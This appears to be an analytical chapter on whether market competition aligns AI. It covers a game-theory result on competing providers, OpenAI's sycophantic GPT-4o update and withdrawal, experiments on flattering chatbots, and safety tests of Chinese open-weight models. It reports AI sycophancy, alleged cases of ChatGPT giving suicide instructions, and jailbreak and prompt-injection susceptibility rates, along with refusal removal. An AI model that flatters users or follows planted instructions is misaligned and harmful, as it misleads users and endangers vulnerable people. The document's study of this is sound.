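Collina and colleagues consider a user who needs advice and several AI providers that each want to influence what the user does. Their example is a doctor who consults medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get well but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

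Here is a version with invented numbers. The doctor cares only about the benefit to the patient. Each company also values that benefit, but gains 2 extra points if the doctor prescribes its drug.

| Prescription | Doctor | Company X | Company Y | Average of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X for Ann | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Drug Y for Ann | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Drug X for Ben | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Drug Y for Ben | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

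Neither company is a safe adviser, because company Y would rather Ann took drug Y and company X would rather Ben took drug X, and both patients would be worse off. But for every option, the average of the two companies' values is exactly 1 more than the doctor's. Adding the same amount to every option's value doesn't change which option is best, so choosing by the average leads to the same decisions as choosing by the doctor's values.

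The convex hull of the providers' interests is the set of all such weighted averages, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. With two providers it's the line between them, and with three it's a triangle. Collina and colleagues require the user's interests to lie in or near the hull. In symbols, there must be weights w and a constant c such that, for every action and every situation,

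**|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε**

where u is the value of the outcome to the user, U₁, U₂ and so on are its values to the providers, and ε is the largest error. In the example ε is zero. The user doesn't have to know the weights, which matter only for the proof.

To see why competition helps, suppose the doctor is about to give Ben drug X by mistake. If the doctor learned the truth, company Y would gain 3 points and company X would lose 1, so company Y has a reason to make its AI tell the truth about Ben. Company X has the same reason to make its AI tell the truth about Ann.

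The general proof considers a Nash equilibrium, in which no provider can gain by changing its own AI's behaviour while the others keep theirs. So no provider can gain by making its AI as helpful to the user as possible. If such help would lead the user to the same decisions whichever AI gave it, every provider must value the equilibrium outcome at least as highly as the outcome with full help. The same must then hold for the weighted average of the providers' interests. The user's interests are within ε of that average, so the user can be at most 2ε worse off than with an aligned AI.

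### Three kinds of user

Collina and colleagues prove versions of this for three ways of using AI. In the simplest, the user talks to all the AIs and acts on everything they reveal. If one aligned AI could have led the user to the best action, the user does at most 2ε worse than that in every equilibrium.

Another version allows for a less calculating user, who honestly reports what they currently believe about each option and then usually, but not always, picks the one that looks best. This user still does nearly as well as possible, apart from extra losses from imperfect estimates and choices. The result also requires, roughly, that what the user knows becomes less useful once they learn what the AI knows, as happens when both have seen noisy versions of the same evidence.

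Finally, the user may test all the AIs and then sign up with the one that gives the best results on average, as a company might choose a supplier after a trial period. The loss is again at most 2ε, and the proof needs no assumption about what each party knows. The user would choose a provider that offered the best possible help, so if the user was doing badly, at least one provider would want to offer it.

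Consulting several AIs is not enough if the providers ignore each other. Collina and colleagues show this with an example involving a judge, a prosecutor who always prefers a conviction, and a defence lawyer who always prefers an acquittal. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The judge's points always equal the sum of the two lawyers' points, so the hull condition holds.

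Suppose that each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge who knows nothing else will convict. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, which is just honest enough for the judge to acquit everyone the lawyer calls innocent. The judge then scores 5/3 on average instead of the possible 2, which is no better than convicting everybody without listening to either lawyer.

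Once the prosecutor notices what the defence is doing, staying silent is no longer the prosecutor's best strategy. Only half of the guilty defendants are being convicted, and revealing the truth would double the prosecutor's average score from 2/3 to 4/3. For AI, this means that consulting several providers helps users most when the providers know they are doing so.

### Do real models meet the condition?

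Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of AI opinions comes closer to a person's than any single AI's does. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios and a set of films, using 100 rephrased versions of the same instruction. For each task, they then found the weighted average of the ratings that best matched a target. The average's squared error was about 52% lower than the best single version's for the moral scenarios and about 71% lower for the films.

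The film result is more convincing because the target was the average rating by real viewers. In the moral scenarios, GPT-4.1-mini with the original instruction also stood in for the human, so any bias built into the model was also in the target. On films, an equally weighted average did worse than the best single version, so the choice of weights matters. Collina and colleagues also compared nine language models with respondents to American opinion surveys. The best mixture of models again came closer to the respondents than the best single model.

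All of these tests measure average error, but the theorem depends on the largest error across all actions and situations. A mixture could match a person well on most questions and still be badly wrong on one that matters.

Collina and colleagues also simulated the contest for a single contract, with up to six providers and a few possible actions. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often better. In most cases, adding a second provider to a monopoly significantly improved the user's results. According to the conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition did not always help when the hull condition failed.

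One reason to expect the condition to hold is that developers may all be aiming at the user's interests and missing in different directions. With enough of them, the misses average out. Collina and colleagues calculate that this is enough to meet the condition, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of providers exceeds

**(ln(2 × actions × situations) − ln δ) / 2ε²**

With 10 possible actions, 10 situations, values between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives 415 independent providers. This is a worst-case bound, so fewer may be enough in practice, but there are far fewer than 415 leading AI companies. Their errors also aren't independent if they train on similar data and imitate each other's products.

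### When the condition fails

The condition fails if all the providers are biased in the same direction. Suppose a third patient, Cal, would gain 6 points from either drug but 6.5 from rest, so the doctor should recommend rest. The companies' combined value is 14 if the doctor prescribes either drug and only 13 if Cal rests. Changing the weights doesn't help, because any weighting makes at least one of the drugs look better than rest. With rest as an option, the smallest possible ε is 0.5. The theorem then guarantees only that the doctor loses no more than 1 point, but choosing rest over a drug gains just 0.5.

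AI companies could easily share this kind of bias. If they all earn more when people spend longer with a chatbot, no mixture of their interests will favour telling a user to log off. The same may be true of flattery if users reward it. More providers would help only if some made their money differently.

Harm to outsiders is a separate problem, because it can be severe even when the condition holds perfectly. The theorem applies only to the user's interests, whatever they are. In the example, Ann and Ben benefit only because the doctor cares about them. If the user were a spammer, competition would lead to AI that is better at helping with spam, at the expense of the people who receive it.

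The model also assumes that the user knows how each AI behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it reveals. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions, and that they model a single set of interests while real users have many. Providers in the model care only about what the user does, but a company that depends on subscriptions also cares a great deal about being chosen. That would strengthen its incentive to help users who can judge the results and weaken its incentive to help those who can't.

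### Why the two results are compatible

El and Zou's simulated shoppers could compare two pitches but couldn't check either against the product. They chose once and never found out whether the watch case was silicone. Nobody had a reason to tell them, because both pitches advertised the same product. A competing manufacturer whose case really was silicone would have had a reason. In Collina and colleagues' setting, by contrast, the user can compare results, and some rival always gains by correcting a serious mistake.

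The papers also differ in whose interests count. In the election task, the candidate is the AI's user and the voters are the audience, so a model that wins more votes serves its user better. If candidates were choosing an AI speechwriter, the theorem would predict that competition gives them what they want, including invented statistics if those win votes. The same goes for an influencer who wants likes. In these two tasks, El and Zou therefore measured mostly harm to people whose interests the theorem doesn't cover.

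Sales are more hopeful than elections because the buyer who is misled also makes the choice. A customer who receives a plastic case can return it, write a bad review and buy from somebody else next time. El and Zou suggest that real people may penalise invented claims that simulated customers can't detect. They could test this by showing the simulated shoppers the original product description next to the two pitches and training the models again. If misrepresentation stopped rising, better information for buyers would be a large part of the remedy in sales. Voters could likewise read the candidate's biography, but those who liked the invented statistics might vote for the candidate anyway, and the result would affect everyone else too.

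## GPT-4o: a model that users preferred and its maker withdrew

El and Zou trained language models on the choices of simulated customers. In April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, partly on the ratings of real users. A trial suggested that users liked the new version, so OpenAI released it to everybody. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people so heavily. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, GPT-5, and some customers protested until they got GPT-4o back.

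### The April 2025 update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers update a model by first training it to imitate good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, with reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, among other things. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

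An example with invented numbers shows how individually harmless changes can add up this way. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total score, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. If the weight of users' tastes starts at zero and two changes each add 20 percentage points, the honest answer wins when each change is tested alone but loses when both are made together.

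A Wall Street Journal report, which ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, attributes much of GPT-4o's popularity to training on users' choices in head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices had hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some employees warned that overusing this feedback could make the model unsafe.

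Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) investigated what happened next for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

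OpenAI also runs a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model before release. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. According to three employees, the team set up an internal channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, says that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing.

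The accounts agree that managers had good test scores and favourable A/B results, and released the model despite the unease of a few experts. OpenAI's checks before launch did not include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Sycophancy also broke OpenAI's own rules. Fortune quotes the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, as saying that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them".

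OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users immediately complained about absurd praise. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The public may have objected to a model that test users had liked because the people who complained were not typical users. People can also enjoy a flattering reply in private but find it harder to take seriously after seeing ChatGPT praise everyone else's ideas online. OpenAI has published too little of its A/B data for outsiders to tell which explanation matters more.

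### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. In a second explanation on 2 May, OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its testers and called the release "the wrong call". It promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests looked good.

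Both explanations omitted the fact that the restored version was also sycophantic. OpenAI went back to a late-March version that staff called GG. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it.

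In this case sycophancy survived as a correlated trait, because the abilities OpenAI wanted came in the same model. Pilgrim and colleagues' token market lost accuracy through a similar correlation, but its payment rule did not account for the unwanted trait, whereas OpenAI knew about the sycophancy when it made its choice.

### The replacement and the protest

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. During its training, developers scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to OpenAI's technical documentation, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. April's mistake had also come from a reward signal. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on live traffic, GPT-5 showed 69% less sycophancy than the latest GPT-4o with free users and 75% less with paying users.

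OpenAI meant GPT-5 to replace GPT-4o altogether. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. The post received 10,000 upvotes. Other users announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

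On Sunday 10 August, three days after the launch, Altman said that GPT-4o would return. In a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, he conceded that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. OpenAI soon restored the model for all paying customers, and VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if it were ever removed again.

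The protest shows that some people felt strongly, but not how many. It was also about more than warmth, since some protesters complained about disrupted routines or wanted their unlimited usage back. These complaints were partly about the inconvenience of switching, which would have caused complaints even if the new model had been better in every way.

Six months later, OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, with 15 days' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which was probably several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying customers, who had to select it from a menu, so the low percentage doesn't show that the other users preferred the newer models.

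OpenAI said that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which users could make warmer or more enthusiastic. This counts as copying under Hodgson and Knudsen's definition, because information about the old model's appeal helped developers reproduce that appeal. A company can therefore withdraw a model and still pass on the trait that made it popular. It is an improvement if developers can keep the warmth without the flattery, but they have to separate the two on purpose.

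### Safer behaviour and daily use

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found a continuing conflict inside OpenAI. Since early 2023, the company had tracked how often people used ChatGPT, and by April 2025 the share who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o by several accounts. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI said in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that an update on 3 October had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%.

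That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to staff. According to four employees with access to the message, Turley said that OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The goals in an attached memo included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI denies that it pursues use for its own sake. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company aims to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and looks at whether they return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is generally a reasonable defence of the measure, since people do return to useful products. But the measure also favoured HH, which OpenAI itself judged to be bad for users.

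The memo shows that managers saw the safer model as a commercial problem. It doesn't prove that OpenAI made ChatGPT less safe to reach its target, since a company can also gain users by making a product faster or more capable. The pressure increased in early December, when Altman declared a "code red" over competition (Fortune, 2025). He also called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Signals of that kind had contributed to the failure in April.

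There is no sign that the safer default made large numbers of users leave. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and 800 million by the autumn. It might have grown faster with a more flattering model, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this.

### What the lawsuits allege

By late November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, filed one of them that August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested that Adam call a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions and gave him instructions for taking his life. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working on better support for people in crisis.

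The claims about what caused the deaths remain allegations. The deaths also can't be blamed only on HH, the update that OpenAI withdrew, because Adam had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March and HH was in use for only a few days in late April. If the claims are right, the fault lay in versions that OpenAI kept.

The New York Times also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Cases like these can't show how often ChatGPT causes harm. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but many of them might have shown these signs without a chatbot. An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have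 harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

Under either explanation, the daily return figure is a poor guide to whether ChatGPT is helping its users. Someone who talks to it for hours every day during a crisis raises the figure as much as someone who uses it productively at work.

### Do people prefer to be flattered?

The A/B tests recorded what users did with HH, but OpenAI ran them with only a small number of people. They also can't isolate the effect of flattery, because HH differed from its predecessor in memory and other features. Research on sycophancy was not much help at the time. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the measurements it reviewed had tested how people perceive sycophantic behaviour.

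Cheng, Lee and colleagues filled part of this gap in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), which reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

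In the real conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 on a seven-point scale. They rated its answers about 9% higher and trusted its competence and integrity more. But they were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

Flattering advice also harms the friend or relative who gets no apology, someone who didn't choose the chatbot and can't switch to another one. Cheng and colleagues analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of the participants who had received critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering advice.

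One of the experiments with imagined conflicts also varied the tone of the reply. Endorsing people's actions made them more willing to return, but a warm, human-sounding style had no significant effect. This suggests that agreement attracted them more than friendliness did. But the experiments compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones, so they don't show that people prefer flattery to a neutral answer.

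For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues asked 500 people to talk briefly about a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed their views, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

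The neutral chatbot may have been unusually cold, because Ibrahim and colleagues added a second step that removed any affirming language from its replies. Real assistants can be kind without agreeing, so some of the 54.6% may have been choosing kindness rather than agreement.

In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, those who used a sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful than those who used a neutral one found theirs. They became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). Similar numbers of people dropped out whichever chatbot they used, but the researchers paid participants to stay, so this is weak evidence about retention in a market.

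In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a limit to how much approval a company can gain by making its models more flattering. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model, four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss political topics with one of the resulting assistants.

| Assistant | Correct answers after repeated pressure to change them | What users thought |
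|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the other three |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction and trust |
| Told to be supportive and avoid direct criticism | 44.7% | No significant difference from no instructions |
| Told to agree even at the expense of accuracy | 8.7% | No significant difference from no instructions |

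The accuracy figures come from automated tests, not from the political discussions, so participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. They may also have disliked the accurate assistant's manner more than its disagreement. With only about 50 people per assistant, the study could have missed modest differences among the other three. Still, it found no evidence that participants preferred the model when it was made more sycophantic than it already was. If that holds elsewhere, markets may make assistants more flattering only up to a point. That level of flattery could still be harmful, because even without special instructions this model agreed with users' stated opinions 72 to 80% of the time, where 50% would have been neutral.

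Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often mentioned when asked what they expected of AI. People's ratings don't match their stated values, which suggests that the ratings reward something else.

Switching to another provider may not help users much. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from seven developers and found that, on average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had agreed that the writer of a post was at fault, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. Under Collina and colleagues' theorem, users have the least protection when most providers share a bias.

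### Where the flattery comes from

OpenAI's explanation of the April update fits a common view that training on human ratings makes models sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this view on three small models whose developers had published intermediate versions and most of the training data. The developers had pre-trained each model on large amounts of text, fine-tuned it on examples of good answers, and then used preference training to teach it to favour the better of two answers.

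After each stage, Yang and colleagues measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it agreed with the user's opinions, and how often it protected the user's self-image in personal matters. The table gives these three sycophancy scores as percentages.

| Test | Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
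| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Protecting self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four others, and left one unchanged. The average change over all nine was 0.3 points.

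OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in a final training stage that rewarded answers whose correctness could be checked. This was one of the largest later increases, and it came from a different source than the others. Soubki and colleagues had found that rewarding only correct answers can teach a model to follow users' hints. Something similar may have happened here, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

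These findings weaken the case that sycophancy originates in users' ratings. A developer who stopped using such ratings would probably still have a sycophantic model, and would also need to change the fine-tuning examples. In April 2025 the thumbs-up signal may have strengthened a tendency that GPT-4o already had.

Yang and colleagues tested models, not people, so their results do not show that users reject sycophancy. How a trait arises is also a separate question from whether it spreads. A mutation can arise by accident and then become common because it helps its carriers, and sycophancy could likewise enter through training examples and persist because users come back for it. The preference data even contained some pressure toward sycophancy, since in all three models the answers marked as better activated an internal pattern associated with it more strongly than the rejected answers did.

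The findings also don't fully rule out human ratings as a source. Many of the fine-tuning examples came from larger models that had been through preference training, so users' tastes may have entered indirectly. The three models also have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference training used fixed, published datasets, whereas OpenAI was using fresh reactions from a product with hundreds of millions of users.

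### Where alignment lost and what restored it

Users, test results and managers all influenced which version of GPT-4o survived, at different steps.

| Step | What happened | Effect on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings in training | OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward | Probably worse |
| A/B tests | Users preferred HH and returned to it more often | HH gained an advantage |
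| Release decision | Managers put the test results above their experts' unease | Worse for all users |
| Withdrawal in April 2025 | OpenAI restored GG | Partly better |
| Replacement in August 2025 | OpenAI made GPT-5 the default | Better for most users |
| Retention | Some paying users demanded GPT-4o and got it back until February 2026 | Worse for those users |

The ratings and A/B tests had favoured the sycophantic version, but it was OpenAI's managers who decided to release this less aligned model. They had the test results, a warning from their own experts and the authority to wait. A company that always released whichever version won its A/B tests would in effect let users' immediate reactions decide, and OpenAI came close to doing that here.

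OpenAI used its central control to restore alignment after the release, first through the rollback and more fully by making GPT-5 the default. The rollback came only after users' complaints had made the fault obvious. GPT-5 is better evidence that a company can correct a popular trait on its own initiative, because OpenAI trained it to be less sycophantic before anyone protested about the change. When users did protest, OpenAI let them keep GPT-4o for a while but did not make it the default again.

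The evidence is weakest on retention. We know that people returned to HH more often during a trial and that some customers threatened to leave over GPT-5, but not how many left or whether they moved to a more flattering competitor. In the terms of the Price equation, this was mostly transmission, because OpenAI changed the model that its existing users received. We therefore learn little from it about whether sycophantic companies take market share from honest ones.

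OpenAI could make these changes quickly because ChatGPT runs on computers it controls. That control also let it retire GPT-4o in stages. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT but continued to offer it to software developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and Ibrahim and colleagues were still running experiments on it in the spring of 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some devoted users tried to build substitutes. If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, they could have kept it, and OpenAI could not have taken it back.

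## Chinese open-weight models in American companies

A developer that publishes an open-weight model can't later withdraw it from users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Since the summer of 2025, Chinese developers have led the world in downloads of open-weight models, and some well-known American companies have built Chinese models into their products. US government testers found that several of these models had weaker safeguards than American ones. Less safe AI systems have therefore spread in a real market. But they were also cheap, capable and easy to modify, so their spread doesn't show that anybody wanted them to be less safe.

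### How an open-weight model spreads

The developer usually publishes the model on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and counts downloads. A company can then run its own copy without paying or notifying the developer. Many users fine-tune their copy and publish the result as a derivative. Hosting businesses run the model on their own computers and charge others to use it. A company can also build the model into a product and sell it under another name.

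*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models. Its data on hosted use came from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads of Chinese models | 97 million (March 2025) | 1.15 billion (March 2026) |
| Total downloads of American models | 177 million (March 2025) | 723 million (March 2026) |
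| Share of new derivatives built on Chinese models | 10% (November 2023) | 70% (February 2026) |
| Share of new derivatives built on Meta's Llama | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) |
| Chinese share of open-model use on OpenRouter | 2.8% (late 2024) | 72.7% (January 2026) |

Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for most downloads of Chinese models. It had been downloaded 942 million times by March 2026, compared with 476 million for Llama. According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), when researchers used only one model family for a paper and it was open-weight, they chose Qwen half the time.

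Download counts are a rough measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so automated software tests inflate the total, and a company that downloads a model once to serve thousands of customers adds only one. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading chatbots. But the OpenRouter figures, which measure text processed, show the same shift towards Chinese models.

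Derivatives can create increasing returns of the kind Arthur described. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen and describes a loop in which adoption leads to new versions, which lead to more adoption.

So far this loop has not protected anyone's lead for long. European models, mainly those of the French company Mistral, were the basis for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4% two years later. Llama replaced Mistral in the lead, and Qwen then replaced Llama. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of open-model use fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero a year later, meaning no Llama model was still among the ten most used. Llama has kept about a tenth of new derivatives, so some developers stay with what they know, but most moved on when something better appeared. Chinese open models overtook American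 ones on performance tests in late 2024, months before they led in downloads. Lambert and Brand think a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who want an open model tend to take the best one.

### Heredity without recall

A derivative model starts from its parent's weights, so it inherits most of what the parent learned, including behaviour that the new developer never examined. This is more literally heredity than when one laboratory imitates the tone of another's chatbot.

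*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructed the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM model had 146 descendants in a tree spanning five generations. The labels that developers attach to models, such as licence, language and task, were more similar among relatives than among randomly chosen models.

They also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than parent and child. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, because two siblings would differ by two sets of changes and a parent and child by only one. Developers must therefore be changing models in similar directions. Over successive generations, licences became more permissive, sometimes contrary to the original model's terms, and documentation got shorter. A developer's conditions on the use of its model, and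 its warnings about the model's faults, can therefore disappear within a few generations. The study measured labels and documentation, not behaviour, so it doesn't show how well a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning.

In the Price equation, these changes belong to the transmission term. Anyone who fine-tunes a model can correct its faults, but only in their own copy. Alibaba could not roll back a faulty Qwen the way OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o. It could publish a better version and delete the old one from Hugging Face, but everyone with a copy would have to decide whether to switch. Some users have deliberately removed the refusals from their copies, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) finds that other users keep such versions available by uploading them again.

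The same permanence protects customers from the supplier, because a company with its own copy of Qwen can keep using it whatever Alibaba or the Chinese government decides.

### What the safety tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is part of the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). It compared them on 19 benchmarks with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss.

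When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested whether outsiders could divert an AI agent from its task by planting instructions in material the agent read. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the leading American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

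The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, had an interest in this outcome. Announcing the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". That interest could have influenced what CAISI chose to test, but it probably doesn't explain a gap between 94% and 8%.

In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By the following spring, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks, although its abilities were about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI reported no safety tests for V4 Pro.

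CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of Chinese government talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% when asked in English. This suggests that political bias depends heavily on language. The English figure is the relevant one for an American company with English-speaking customers.

The most detailed later evaluation is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model that was probably the most capable open-weight one when it came out that June. The results were mixed:

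- None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried could divert GLM-5.2 from its task. It also held out longer against newly devised attacks than other open-weight models did, though not as long as closed American ones.
- It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused when CAISI set it to work on developing attacks step by step.
- It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

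CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, while the American models had their developers' additional filters on. This is a fair comparison of what a user gets in each case, but part of the difference comes from the filters, not from how the developers trained the models. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 could add its own filters. Anyone running the model privately could also remove its refusals, as CAISI notes is true of open-weight models in general.

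Later models don't show steady progress on safety. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time and failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Chinese developers. But GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

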